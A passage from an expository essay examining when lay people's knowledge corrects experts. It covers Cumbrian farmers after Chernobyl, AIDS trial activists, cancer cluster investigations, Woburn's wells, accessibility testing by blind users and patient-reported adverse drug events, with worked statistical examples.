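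Some farmers asked for data, which was more useful than naming a culprit. The ministry had said that there was no significant contamination before Chernobyl, and these farmers wanted to see the earlier measurements from the high fells. The ministry first referred them to a document containing only later data, and then to figures from the lowland coast. Officials had nothing else to send because, as Nisbet confirms, nobody had measured the nearby uplands. Researchers had studied sheep closer to the plant. *137Cs uptake by sheep grazing tidally-inundated and inland pastures* describes fieldwork on a saltmarsh in 1982 and on pastures beside the works in 1984. The farmers could not have established where the caesium came from, but they had found that no measurements supported the ministry's assurance.

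### A limit that measured the wrong thing

The limit of 1,000 becquerels per kilogram eventually became a specification failure too, and this time experts corrected it. The limit applied to the concentration in a single animal, but a consumer's risk depends on the total radioactivity swallowed over a year. Wearne explains that the two were closely connected in 1986, when many sheep were over the limit and someone might have eaten a lot of such meat. Once few sheep exceeded it, keeping those few out of the food supply made almost no difference to anyone's dose.

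Radiation scientists measure dose in millisieverts, a unit that takes account of the harm radiation does to the body. An adult receives about 0.013 millisieverts for every 1,000 becquerels of caesium-137 swallowed. Someone who ate 20 kilograms of lamb in a year, all of it exactly at the limit, would take in 20,000 becquerels and receive

20 × 0.013 = 0.26 millisieverts.

The usual reference level for long-term exposure is 1 millisievert a year.

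The Food Standards Agency surveyed sheep in the summers of 2010 and 2011, when they came off the fells and their caesium levels were highest. It then estimated the dose to someone who ate 20 kilograms of unusually contaminated sheep meat a year, all from one restricted farm. The estimates ranged from under 0.05 to 0.21 millisieverts. A farm in England or Wales could leave the scheme only if no sheep in its flock exceeded the limit in summer surveys two years in a row. In England, only four sheep had failed a test before sale since 1991, all on one farm in 2004.

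Farmers and their unions had kept asking how long the controls would last, but the new approach came from guidance that the International Commission on Radiological Protection published in 2007 and 2009. Farmers also disagreed about whether the controls should go. The National Farmers' Union in north-west England reported that every restricted farmer it had consulted wanted them lifted. A number of farmers, mostly in Wales, wanted to keep them, although the limit they enforced no longer protected anyone. These farmers accepted that the meat was safe but reasonably feared that customers would stop buying Welsh lamb if some of it exceeded the old limit.

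Nisbet's account suggests that consultation did little to expose the problem. For 20 years, the farmers, officials and scientists who took part overwhelmingly favoured keeping the monitoring. In 1997 they considered alternatives, such as dosing sheep with Prussian blue, which reduces the uptake of caesium from the gut. They rejected many of these, partly to protect the image of upland lamb as a natural product, and the restrictions stayed in place.

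### AIDS activists and the rules of drug trials

Unlike the Cumbrian farmers, who had no way of making the ministry listen, AIDS activists had leverage because researchers could not test drugs without patients. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance and compare the results. The method was still fairly new, as the National Academies date the modern approach to testing treatments to the 1940s and 1950s. To keep the comparison clean, AIDS trials in the 1980s often admitted only patients whose laboratory results fell within a set range, and excluded people who were taking other drugs or had taken them before.

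*The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how activists attacked rules that excluded patients from drug trials because of earlier treatment. Terry Sutton had an eye infection that was likely to blind him, and he wanted to join a trial of a new drug for it. The researchers excluded him because he had already taken another drug for the infection. Sutton said his roommate was putting off treatment altogether to remain eligible for a better trial later.

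The activists, many of them from the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP), argued that such rules spoiled the data they were supposed to protect. Desperate patients lied to get into trials, or joined them and took forbidden medicines in secret. An invented trial shows how much this matters. Suppose that 40% of untreated patients get worse within a year, compared with 20% of those on the drug, a difference of 20 percentage points. If 30% of the untreated group secretly obtain the drug, the share of that group who get worse falls to

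0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 20% = 34%.

The apparent difference shrinks to 14 points, and the researchers need about twice as many patients to detect it reliably. They would not know why, because the patients have good reason not to tell them.

The activists challenged several parts of the system, with varying results.

| Rule or practice | Activists' objection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Trials admitted a narrow range of patients, mostly middle-class white men | It was unfair, and the results might not apply to other people who would use the drug | Researchers widened the entry criteria and recruited more varied patients |
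| Patients could not take other medicines during a trial | They would take them anyway and hide it | More trials allowed other medicines |
| Some patients received a placebo | This was unethical for anyone seriously ill | By 1994 nearly all treatment activists accepted placebos where no treatment was known to work |
| Regulators waited for proof that a drug helped patients | Dying patients could not wait | Regulators began to approve drugs on early laboratory signs |

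The activists had to learn the science to argue about such matters. They usually began with the written plan for a trial and worked backwards to the biology and statistics it relied on. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing every word he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Brenda Lein took home a stack of papers about a foot high and understood none of it until she had read it about ten times.

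The activists eventually impressed researchers. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that Harrington's first talk to the committee was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but said Harrington later became a "very sophisticated important contributor". Epstein also records that large demonstrations made officials pay attention, and that researchers had to deal with activists who could influence whether patients enrolled in trials.

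Experts already knew about much of what the activists objected to. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a professor of medicine at Yale, had distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use uniform patients to get a clean answer, from "pragmatic" ones, which accept the messy conditions of ordinary practice. An AIDS newsletter introduced the distinction to activists in 1988. Many of the changes they won were already standard in cancer trials, as statisticians who had moved from cancer to AIDS knew. Activists thus mostly strengthened one side of an existing dispute. But patients knew better than the designers how many of them were breaking the trial rules, and why.

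Epstein set out to explain how the activists became credible, not to measure whether the new trials gave better answers. A committee may accept an argument because it is right or because protesters are pressing it to agree. The prediction that patients would cheat less under looser rules was plausible and testable, but the committee's acceptance does not show that it was correct.

### Second thoughts about faster approval

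As activists gained experience, some of them came to agree with the researchers. In 1988 members of ACT UP in New York had called it unethical to give a placebo to any group of seriously ill people. A few years later, with no cure expected soon and the benefits of existing drugs in doubt, some leading activists wanted strict trials that would produce hard data. Others accused them of being seduced by science and losing touch with the people they spoke for.

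Faster approval caused the most serious doubts. In 1991 American regulators approved the HIV drug ddI because it slightly raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. *TAG at 20*, by Treatment Action Group, recounts that they did so before the trial had shown whether the rise helped anyone. Regulators issued formal rules for such approvals in 1992. By the time it published this account, the group, founded by former members of ACT UP, had watched the consequences for years.

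The activists had helped to replace a slow measure with a quick one, and some of them now suspected that the quick one measured the wrong thing. Treatment Action Group's *FDA Regulation of Anti-HIV Drugs* criticizes the change sharply. If small studies of laboratory measures produce good results and large trials produce bad ones, companies have a financial reason to avoid the large trials. With another drug, ddC, regulators had stopped asking whether it was safe and effective and were asking whether further studies were possible or they should simply approve it.

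The argument continues over cancer drugs given accelerated approval. Researchers reported that 41% of the drugs they studied had not improved survival or quality of life in later trials after more than five years. BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice* attacked the study for suggesting that about half of such drugs are useless. A drug that has not yet shown a benefit may still have one, but patients who take it in the meantime don't know whether it does.

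It was also unclear whom the activists represented. Most of the leaders were white, well-educated, middle-class men, and activist groups in several cities formally split, partly because other activists resented the leaders' access to officials. Michelle Roland, an activist who later trained as a doctor, told Epstein: "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." Black Americans had reason to be warier of medical experiments, because government researchers in the Tuskegee study had left Black men with syphilis untreated. The philosopher de Melo Martin argues that collaborating with patients can improve research methods, but that it is hard, in both theory and practice, to find fair procedures for representing their values.

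### Used as directed

The dispute over the herbicide 2,4,5-T centred on a condition in a safety assessment, that people use it as directed. Farmers and foresters used it to kill brushwood and weeds. It was also one of the two ingredients of Agent Orange, which American forces sprayed in Vietnam, and making it always left traces of a highly toxic dioxin. Around 1980 the National Union of Agricultural and Allied Workers campaigned for a British ban. The Advisory Committee on Pesticides, which advised ministers, reviewed the evidence and concluded that the herbicide was safe if used as directed.

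*Citizen Science* (1995), by the sociologist Alan Irwin, describes a British dispute over the herbicide 2,4,5-T, which a government advisory committee had judged safe when used as directed. Farmworkers replied that they could not use it as directed. Instructions wore off the drums or went missing, protective clothing and equipment were often unavailable, and employers wanted the spraying finished whatever the weather. The committee's conclusion could be correct and still be a poor guide to the risk to people on farms.

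Invented numbers show how large the gap could be. Suppose a day's spraying carries a one-in-a-million risk of illness if the worker follows every instruction, and a one-in-a-thousand risk otherwise. If workers depart from the instructions on one day in ten, the average risk is

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000, a hundred times the figure for correct use. Better toxicology would refine the first number, but nearly all the risk comes from how often conditions on the farm differ from those on the label.

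Approving the herbicide was a specification failure if the instructions to wear protective clothing were impractical for ordinary farms, because the assessment then rested on an untrue assumption. If a typical employer could have complied without much trouble, it would be fair to call the problem an implementation fault, in which some people didn't follow the rules and the remedy was to enforce them. Someone could have settled much of the question by visiting farms during the spraying season.

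The union also collected members' reports of illness, miscarriages and birth defects in their families after contact with the spray. The committee was not persuaded that the herbicide had caused them. There was no unexposed group for comparison, so these medical claims were much weaker than the workers' account of how spraying was done. Ministers did not grant the ban.

### The cases nobody writes up

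These histories establish that people without formal training can know things that matter to a specification and that the people who wrote it overlooked. One sound case is enough to establish this, and the valley grass case is sound. The histories also show how the knowledge arose. The farmers had rationed grass for years, which gave them a contributory expertise the scientists lacked, and patients and sprayers knew which rules people were breaking.

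Case histories like these cannot show how often lay objections are right, however many are collected. Suppose affected people challenge experts in 1,000 disputes and are right in 100. Authors find the successes more interesting, so they write about 30 of them and only 9 of the 900 failures. Anyone who reads all 39 accounts will find the affected people right in 77%. If they had instead been right in 500 disputes, and authors had again written about 30 successes and 9 failures, the reader would see the same 77%. To estimate the true rate, a reader would need to know how authors chose their cases, which they seldom explain.

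The published cases are not independent of one another either. *The science of the lambs* (2009), about the Cumbrian farmers, comes immediately before a chapter on AIDS activists in the popular book *The Golem at Large*. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical review of a book about local environmental disputes, says the book seems to have been modelled on Wynne's study. The book's researchers interviewed residents after a problem had arisen, which excludes every case in which residents raised a false alarm.

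Retellings of a single case can be selective too. Those of the Cumbrian case mention the fences but omit the steam from the cooling towers. *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996) gives a fuller picture of AIDS, because half the book covers the dispute over what caused the disease. Some people with AIDS and part of the gay press took up the claim that HIV was harmless, which was wrong and dangerous to anyone who refused treatment because of it. They had the same illness as the treatment activists and much the same reasons to distrust officials.

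Hindsight is a further difficulty. Wynne's team interviewed farmers after the three-week forecast had failed, when both farmers and ecologists knew which warnings would have been right. Letters, minutes and dated newsletters are better evidence because they record what people said at the time. To estimate a success rate, a researcher could, for example, take every objection that a ministry received in a given year and follow each one to its outcome, including those that came to nothing.

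## How often lay claims about causes hold up when tested

Unlike case histories, American health department records come close to a full list of one kind of complaint, that a neighbourhood has too much cancer. Residents with this worry often call the state, and some calls lead to a formal investigation with a written report. Goodman, Naiman and colleagues (2012), in *Cancer clusters in the USA*, looked for every public report on such an investigation between 1990 and 2011. They found 428 investigations, covering 567 cancers or groups of cancers that had worried a community.

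| Result | Number | Share of the 567 |
|---|---|---|
| Statistically significant excess of cases | 72 | 13% |
| Some evidence of a link to a suspected exposure | 3 | 0.5% |
| Clear cause | 1 | 0.2% |

The clear cause was asbestos. Around Charleston, South Carolina, 19 people had cancer of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, about four times the expected rate. Twelve had worked at the naval shipyard. Researchers already knew that shipyard asbestos causes this cancer, so the investigation explained the cluster but found no new danger. The source was also a workplace rather than neighbourhood pollution. The other two links, in Woburn, Massachusetts, and Toms River, New Jersey, were much less certain.

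The table does not exactly measure how often residents' theories about causes were right, because many callers did not offer one. In Illinois, which supplied about a third of the investigations, the reports named no suspected exposure for 137 clusters. Goodman and colleagues also left out clusters among workers, where investigators have had more success. However, health departments may receive 1,000 to 2,000 inquiries a year about disease clusters and settle most of them in the first phone call. The 428 had passed that screening, so the concern behind a typical call is probably confirmed less often.

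Health agencies still rely on these figures. The National Cancer Institute's *cancer clusters fact sheet* repeats them, although it mistakenly gives the number of investigations as 576. More recent evidence is mixed. *Cancer Characteristics, Definitions, and Recent Investigations*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reviews studies published between 2010 and 2020 and reports that several found a significant association between a cancer and an exposure. But these were journal articles, and only five of the 428 earlier investigations came from journals. Journals may prefer studies that find an association, much as writers of case histories prefer successful challenges.

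### How chance produces a cluster

People tend to underestimate how common cancer is. *A Standardized Approach to Non-Infectious Disease Cluster Investigations* (Britt, Beam and colleagues, 2026) describes an American Air Force Reserve unit on a closed base with known toxic contamination. The unit listed 18 members who had developed various cancers over ten years, while a group of that size and age would normally have had about 50.

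Rarer diseases cause a different problem, because a few cases can make a large difference to a local rate. Suppose a town expects six cases of childhood leukaemia in ten years and has exactly six. Four of the children happen to live in one district, which contains a tenth of the town's children. Anyone who draws a line around that district will compare four cases with an expected

6 × 0.1 = 0.6,

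and conclude that the rate is nearly seven times normal. If the town has ten districts of equal size, the chance that one of them contains at least four of the six cases is about 1.3%. Among 1,000 such towns, all perfectly average, about 13 will have a district like this, and those are the towns whose residents will call the health department.

Residents can choose the boundary, years, age group and type of cancer after seeing the cases, and each choice adds another way to find a cluster that arose by chance. Epidemiologists compare this to a Texan who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole. Goodman and colleagues cite a county-by-county analysis of 85 cancers in Minnesota that found 100,000 "clusters", of which 1,500 were statistically significant.

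Some of the 72 confirmed excesses must also be due to chance. A standard significance test wrongly finds an excess in about one place in 40, so it would produce around 14 false excesses among 567 places even if nobody had picked them for looking unusual. A better test fixes the boundary and the disease first, then counts cases that nobody has yet looked at.

### What a failed investigation leaves open

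Small numbers can also make a real cause hard to detect. Suppose a town would normally average two cases of a disease in ten years, and polluted water doubles that to four. To call an excess significant at the 5% level, investigators would need at least six cases, because even at the normal risk, five or more would occur slightly over 5% of the time. With an average of four, six or more cases occur only 21% of the time, so investigators would miss the doubled risk in about four out of five such towns.

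Clusters are also harder to detect because most adult cancers appear decades after the exposure that started them, and by then many exposed people have moved away and newcomers have replaced them. CDC also warns that a badly chosen boundary can hide a cluster as well as create one. For example, a water main may run through parts of several census tracts, so no single tract has an obvious excess of cases.

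Even a large excess may remain unexplained. Rubin, Holmes and colleagues (2006) report in *Investigating Childhood Leukemia in Churchill County, Nevada* that 16 children with ties to the county developed acute leukaemia between 1997 and 2002, when fewer than two cases would be expected. Investigators tested blood, urine and cheek cells for 139 chemicals but did not link any exposure to the disease. Another group later argued that the timing and locations of the cases suggested an infection. Goodman and colleagues note that only three of the investigations they reviewed had considered an infectious cause, so residents and officials may often have been looking for the wrong kind of cause.

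The low success rate is good evidence that reports of clusters seldom lead to a proven cause, but weaker evidence about how often a cause exists.

### Testing whether people can sense a signal

Some people get headaches, fatigue or other symptoms that they attribute to electromagnetic fields from phone masts, wireless routers or power lines. The symptoms are real, and many of these people say they react within minutes, which makes their explanation much easier to test than a theory about cancer. In a provocation study, researchers switch a signal on and off in random order and ask participants how they feel and whether they think it is on. In a double-blind study, neither the participants nor the staff who deal with them know when the signal is on.

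Eltiti, Wallace and colleagues (2007), in *Does Short-Term Exposure to Mobile Phone Base Station Signals Increase Symptoms*, tested 56 people who reported being sensitive to such signals and 120 who did not. In an opening session where everyone knew when the signal was on, the sensitive group felt worse during exposure. In the double-blind sessions, they could not tell when it was on. *Electrohypersensitivity* cites a review of 40 provocation studies in which sensitive people also identified exposure no better than chance. The most likely explanation for their acute reactions is a nocebo effect, in which expecting harm produces symptoms.

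In *Sensitivity to Mobile Phone Base Station Signals* (2008), Cohen, Carlo and colleagues argued that Eltiti's data showed a reaction to the signals that a nocebo effect could not explain. Twelve of the 56 sensitive participants (21%) also withdrew after the open session, compared with 5% of the others. If those 12 were the most sensitive, the blinded sessions could have missed them. *The Critical Importance of Molecular Biomarkers and Imaging* criticizes such tests because laboratories may not remove all background fields, and argues that researchers should look for physical changes in the body instead of relying on what people report.

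Background fields are a fair concern when testing someone who reacts to everything. They matter less for someone who says a particular mast causes a headache within minutes, since that person normally notices the mast against the same background. Provocation studies can't rule out slower effects. Observational research on long-term exposure to radio signals has also found no link with such symptoms, though this evidence is less certain. On present evidence, lowering the legal limit for phone masts would probably not help these people, who still need treatment for their symptoms.

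### A change the vaccine trials did not ask about

The large trials of COVID-19 vaccines did not ask participants about changes to their periods. Once vaccination campaigns began, many people reported changes unprompted. The review *Menstrual disorders following COVID-19 vaccination* includes an analysis of 24,090 such reports, a third of which concerned absent or infrequent periods.

As with other suspected drug reactions, the reports alone could not show that the vaccine was responsible. Periods vary from month to month, and when millions of people receive a vaccine, some will have an unusual cycle soon afterwards by coincidence. But many people had been recording their cycles in phone apps for months before vaccination, so researchers could measure the change without relying on memory.

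Alison Edelman and colleagues used app records from 19,622 people, of whom 14,936 were vaccinated. Vaccinated people's cycles lengthened by an average of 0.71 days with the first dose and 0.56 days with the second, compared with those of unvaccinated people. *Covid-19 vaccination and menstrual cycle length in the Apple Women’s Health Study* found increases of 0.50 days with the first dose and 0.39 days with the second for the Pfizer and Moderna mRNA vaccines, and 1.26 days for the single-dose Johnson & Johnson vaccine. In both studies, cycles then returned to their usual length. In *Older adolescents and young adults may be at higher risk for changes* (2025), Payne, Edelman and colleagues described a small, temporary increase as a consistent finding in adult women.

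An average of 0.7 days sounds too short for anyone to notice, but averages can conceal large individual changes. If seven people in 100 had a cycle ten days longer than usual and the other 93 had no change, the average increase would be

(7 × 10) ÷ 100 = 0.7 days.

The small average delay is therefore consistent with a report of a much later period, but it doesn't show that the vaccine caused that delay. Edelman's study also excluded people who used hormonal contraception or had existing gynaecological conditions, so its figures may not apply to them.

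The people who reported changes had found an effect that was missing from the trials' list of outcomes. The effect is too small and brief to change the case for the vaccines, but a trial designer who knew about it would have reason to ask participants about it. Because the trials didn't ask, doctors could not tell patients what to expect.

### What people can see for themselves

Across these cases, people were more reliable about what had happened to them and what nobody had measured than about hidden causes. The Cumbrian farmers also fit this pattern, since they were right about the missing measurements but probably wrong about Sellafield. Claims that an area has too much cancer fall somewhere in between, because residents can know about every case on their street without knowing how many cases a normal street has.

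The vaccine reports are a partial exception, since people named a cause and were right. But they knew exactly when they were vaccinated, the change followed within weeks, and researchers could compare them with unvaccinated people. Timing alone would not have established the cause, as the false link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism shows.

### The wells at Woburn

Residents of Woburn, an industrial city of about 35,000 people near Boston, complained about their water, counted cases of leukaemia and blamed the water for them. The sociologist Phil Brown called this kind of investigation "popular epidemiology", and Woburn is probably its best-known example. The evidence differs greatly from one part of the residents' claim to another.

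Residents of east Woburn were right that something was wrong with their water. CDC's *Cancer in Woburn, Massachusetts* (1981) records that they complained of its smell, taste and colour, and that it corroded dishwashers and stained clothes. In 1979, tests found industrial solvents, including trichloroethylene, in two city wells, G and H, and the state had the wells shut down. However, complaints about Woburn's water went back a century and the wells had opened only in 1964, so the bad taste was not evidence of solvents in particular.

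Their count of leukaemia cases was also sound. In the early 1970s, a family whose young son had leukaemia learned from neighbours of two more cases a few blocks away. In October 1979 a clergyman, Bruce Young, told the mayor and the press that he knew of ten cases in one area over 15 years. A Boston specialist, John Truman, had also noticed the pattern, and told CDC that December that he had treated six children from the same six blocks. CDC confirmed 12 cases in the city between 1969 and 1979, when 5.3 were expected. Six were in one census tract, where 0.8 were expected.

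A tract that expects 0.8 cases has a probability of about 0.00018 of having six or more by chance. That seems to exclude coincidence, but nobody chose this tract before seeing the cases. In a country with 40,000 similar tracts, chance alone would produce about

40,000 × 0.00018 ≈ 7

like it. The tract does have something that most of the others would lack, which is a contaminated water supply.

Whether that water caused the leukaemia is much less certain. The CDC could not establish a link in 1981 because it had too little data on past pollution. Harvard researchers reported an association in 1984. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Woburn Childhood Leukemia Follow-up Study* (1997) used a model of the city's pipes to estimate how much water from the two wells had reached each home. It compared each of 21 children with leukaemia, including most of those in the Harvard study,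 with two similar children who did not have the disease.

The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of leukaemia in exposed and unexposed children. A ratio of 1 means no difference. For children whose mothers could have drunk the water during pregnancy, the ratio was 8.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 94.67, so the data are compatible with anything from a slightly lower risk to one almost 95 times as high. Later summaries tend to omit this range. For example, the National Association of Chronic Disease Directors' *Reducing Environmental and Occupational Cancer Risks Toolkit* says only that the children had an "8-fold increased risk".

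Two findings support the residents' claim. The risk rose with the amount of well water delivered during pregnancy, a statistically significant trend. No new case appeared between the end of the study period in August 1989 and early 1994, long after the wells had closed.

Other findings count against them. The children diagnosed after 1979 had been born in homes spread more evenly across the city. Deaths from childhood leukaemia had begun to rise between 1959 and 1963, before the wells opened. The study also found an odds ratio of 10.17 for having been breast-fed, a result that was significant on its own but that nobody could explain. A study of so few children is likely to produce such oddities, and the trend in pregnancy may be another. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health reports that outside reviewers thought its draft conclusions might be too strong for the data.

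Evidence from other places has not settled the matter. Similar solvents contaminated drinking water at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina. *Environmental Pollution and Risk of Childhood Cancer* reports that a study there found an odds ratio of 1.69 for childhood blood cancers after exposure to one of them, with an interval from 0.5 to 4.8. *Kidney Cancer Risk Associated with Historic Groundwater Trichloroethylene Contamination* (Andrew, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes trichloroethylene as a well-documented cause of kidney cancer, but the risk from groundwater at home as much less clear.

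The residents' explanation for the leukaemia is therefore plausible but unproven. The city did not need to settle it before acting, because solvents in the drinking water were reason enough to close the wells. The wells had closed months before Young announced his count.

### The village that kept the leaves

Residents of Jangjeom, a South Korean village of about 100 people, have a stronger case. In 2017 they asked the government to investigate their cancers, which they blamed on the smell and waste water from a fertilizer plant 500 metres away. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Cancer cluster among small village residents near the fertilizer plant in Korea*, found 13 cases between 2010 and 2016, about twice the expected 6.35. The risk relative to neighbouring areas rose with length of residence, from 1.57 times as high for people who had lived there at least three years to 1.99 times for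 those who had lived there at least seven.

Lim and colleagues strongly suspected the plant but did not consider a causal link proven, partly because they could not measure each person's exposure or adjust for smoking. The environment ministry officially recognised a link, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fertilizer Factory Owner Responsible for Cancer Outbreak*. Residents of Buyeo County, also in South Korea, had a similar fear about waste they suspected a company had buried illegally. Asia Business Daily's *No Link Between Illegal Waste Burial at Former Saemyeong Enterprise Site* reports that a health survey found no direct connection with their cancers.

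The Jangjeom villagers also had physical evidence. The plant had been illegally making fertilizer from tobacco leaves, and official waste records showed that it had used 2,242 tons of them. The villagers had kept some imported leaves that did not appear in those records. The researchers tested these leaves and found high concentrations of nitrosamines, a group of chemicals that includes two known human carcinogens. They also found traces of the same chemicals in dust at five of 15 sites in the village, but at none of the five sites in two villages farther from the plant.

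## Studies in which both groups examine the same thing

Investigators in Woburn and Jangjeom tested claims that residents had already made, so their results don't show what the residents overlooked. A few researchers have instead compared what lay people and experts found in the same website, hospital stay or medical problem. They can use the two lists of findings to estimate each group's unique yield, the real faults that only that group found.

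### Blind users and the accessibility guidelines

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, publishes guidelines on making websites usable for disabled people. Several countries base their accessibility laws on them. Version 2.0, from 2008, consists of criteria that a developer can test, such as whether every image has a text description.

*Guidelines are Only Half of the Story* (Power, Freire and colleagues, 2012) compared these criteria with the experience of 32 blind people who used screen readers, which read web pages aloud. Ten of them tried each of 16 websites, doing tasks such as booking concert tickets while describing what they were doing and rating the severity of each problem. They encountered 1,383 problems, and the researchers judged whether any criterion clearly addressed each one.

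| Result | Share of problems | Type of fault |
|---|---|---|
| No criterion clearly addressed the problem | 49.6% | Specification failure |
| A criterion addressed it, but the website did not meet it | 42.0% | Implementation fault |
| A criterion addressed it, and the website met it | 8.4% | Specification failure |

At least 58% of the problems could therefore have occurred on a website that followed the guidelines perfectly. An audit found no violations on the home page of one of the 16 sites, yet the ten users encountered 51 problems on that site and rated 18 of them major or catastrophic.

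Some criteria addressed the right subject but required too little. Users could not tell where a link led in 117 cases, and in 41 of these the website had done what the guidelines recommended. Other cases are closer to preferences. For example, a video passed if it came with a full text description, but some users wanted a spoken one.

In a mailing-list discussion archived as WebAIM's *Guidelines are only half of the story* (2012), the accessibility specialist Andrew Kirkpatrick agreed that the problems were real but doubted that they all belonged in an accessibility standard. In the largest group that the guidelines did not cover, with 187 problems, information was missing from a page where users expected it or appeared on a page where they didn't. Sighted people get lost in the same way. Power and colleagues had anticipated this objection in their paper, noting that blind people rate such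 shared problems as more severe than sighted people do. Excluding the six categories that the guidelines did not address at all, including broken links and slow pages, raises coverage only from 50% to about 62%.

Earlier studies of version 1.0 of the guidelines also found large gaps. In 2004 Britain's Disability Rights Commission reported that the guidelines did not cover 45% of the problems disabled people met on 100 websites. In a smaller study, with seven users and two websites, the figure was 73%. The consortium has since published versions 2.1 and 2.2, so coverage may now be better.

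Following the guidelines probably still helps. Power and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the number of problems between sites that met version 2.0 and sites that didn't, but very few sites met it. By their counts, the seven sites that conformed, or missed the lowest level by a single violation, averaged 59 problems, and the other nine averaged 108.

The study does not give a strict unique yield, because it counts encounters, so one broken link met by ten users counts as ten problems. It also does not list the violations that users failed to notice. There must have been many, since one ticket seller's home page alone had 1,118 violations. Some criteria protect deaf people or people who can't use a mouse, and a blind tester has no particular reason to notice when a site breaks those.

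Nor did the study set experts to work on the same sites. In a separate experiment that Power and colleagues cite, 20% of the problems that experts reported under version 2.0 were false, and the experts missed 32% of the true ones. If experts had found 68% of the faults that broke a criterion on these 16 websites, they would have caught

0.42 × 0.68 ≈ 29%

of the problems that blind users met. This is a rough figure, but more careful experts could raise it only to 42% as long as they checked against the same guidelines.

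### How much experts differ from one another

Companies usually check a product's design for faults in one of two ways. In a usability test, ordinary people try to complete a task with the product while an evaluator watches and lists the problems. In an expert inspection, specialists examine the product themselves, often with a checklist.

In 2001 the usability researcher Robert Bailey combined three comparisons of the two methods. For every real problem that experts found, they raised about 1.2 false alarms and missed about 0.6 real problems. This means that about 45% of the problems they reported were real, and that they found about 63% of the real problems.

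However, in comparisons like these a "false alarm" is a predicted problem that no test user ran into. Suppose a fault stops one user in 20. The chance that a test with five users misses it is

0.95^5 ≈ 77%,

so an expert who predicted it correctly would usually be marked wrong. The choice of testers matters too. If everyone who tries a pedestrian crossing is young and healthy, a warning about slow walkers will look like a false alarm.

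A larger comparison in 2008 found no practical difference between the results of user testing and inspection. Rolf Molich and Joseph Dumas had 17 professional teams evaluate a New York hotel's website, nine by testing it with users and eight by inspecting it. The 17 teams reported 340 problems in total, 205 of which were reported by only one team. Molich and Dumas could not establish that the inspections had produced false alarms.

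Experts disagree even when they watch the same users. In *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998) had four evaluators analyse the same recordings of four test sessions. Of the 93 problems the evaluators listed, 20% were found by all four and 46% by only one. They agreed more on severe problems, of which 41% were found by all four and 22% by only one.

About 43 of the 93 problems were each found by only one of the four evaluators, so each evaluator found an average of 11 that the other three had missed. A lay reviewer who joined them and found 11 new problems would therefore have added no more than one of these evaluators typically added to the other three.

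*The evaluator effect*, Hertzum and Jacobsen's review of eleven studies, found this disagreement among both novice and experienced evaluators, for both trivial and severe problems. According to MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*, agreement between evaluators ranges from 5% to 65%. Some of the disagreement may come from scoring, since people also disagree about whether two descriptions refer to the same problem.

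### What patients know about their own hospital stay

Researchers usually read patients' records to count adverse events, which are injuries caused by medical care rather than by illness. In 2008 Joel Weissman and colleagues compared this method with interviews of 998 adults who had recently been in hospital in Massachusetts. Doctors reviewed both the records and the interviews, so an injury a patient described counted only if a doctor accepted it as an adverse event. The interviews revealed at least one adverse event for 23% of patients, compared with 11% for the records.

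Weissman and colleagues measured agreement between the two sources with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.20. By chance alone, the sources would agree about 71% of patients:

0.23 × 0.11 + 0.77 × 0.89 ≈ 0.71.

A kappa of 0.20 means that agreement between the two sources was a fifth of the way from the level expected by chance to full agreement, which puts it at about 77%. If *x* is the share of patients with an event in both sources, the share with an event in neither is 1 − 0.23 − 0.11 + *x*. These two shares must add up to 0.77, so *x* is a little over 5%.

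| | Event in the record | No event in the record |
|---|---|---|
| **Event in the interview** | 5% | 18% |
| **No event in the interview** | 6% | 71% |

Interviews alone identified about three times as many patients with an event as records alone did, but interviews missed roughly half of the patients whose records showed an event. For example, a patient may never learn that a blood test showed kidney damage. The true overlap could be even smaller, because a patient counted in both sources may have described a different event from the one in the record.

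Records revealed 11 serious preventable events, and interviews revealed another 21. Nine of these 21 happened after the patient had gone home, where hospital staff could not see them. The interviews may have missed others because they took place six to twelve months later and only with people well enough to take part.

*Against the silence* describes a smaller study by Saul Weingart and colleagues, who interviewed 228 patients during their hospital stay and again had doctors classify what the patients reported. They identified 20 adverse events. The medical records mentioned 11 of them, but the hospital's incident reporting system contained none. Hospital staff had therefore known about more than half of the events, but a manager who relied on incident reports would not have learned of any.

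Many adverse events are implementation faults, as when a nurse gives the wrong dose of a correctly prescribed drug. But the method for counting them is part of a specification. A hospital that promises to reduce harm, and measures harm from its records, can meet its target while patients still suffer injuries that the records omit. Counting complaints wouldn't solve this. *Consumer perceptions of safety in hospitals* points out that older people are the most at risk of adverse events and the least likely to complain.

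### Combining patients' and professionals' drug reports

Britain's Yellow Card scheme collects reports of suspected side effects from patients and carers as well as from health professionals and drug companies. *Pharmacogenetics and adverse drug reports* dates the scheme to the 1960s, after the thalidomide disaster.

In a study published in 2011, Anthony Avery's team compared 5,180 reports of suspected drug reactions from patients with 20,949 from professionals, all made between October 2005 and September 2007. According to *Patient Participation and the Use of Ehealth Tools for Pharmacoviligance*, patients listed more suspected reactions per report and described them in more detail. The two groups reported similar proportions of serious reactions but differed in the drugs and reactions they reported.

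Regulators search such reports for signals, which are pairs of a drug and a reaction that appear together more often than expected. One common method divides the reaction's share of reports for that drug by its share of reports for other drugs. A ratio of at least 2, based on three or more reports, may justify a closer look. Avery's team found that adding patients' reports to professionals' created more new signals than it removed from those found when the professionals' reports were analysed alone.

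An invented example shows how extra information can erase a signal.

| | Professionals | Patients | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions reported for the drug | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Of these, liver damage | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Reactions reported for other drugs | 10,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Of these, liver damage | 200 | 30 | 230 |
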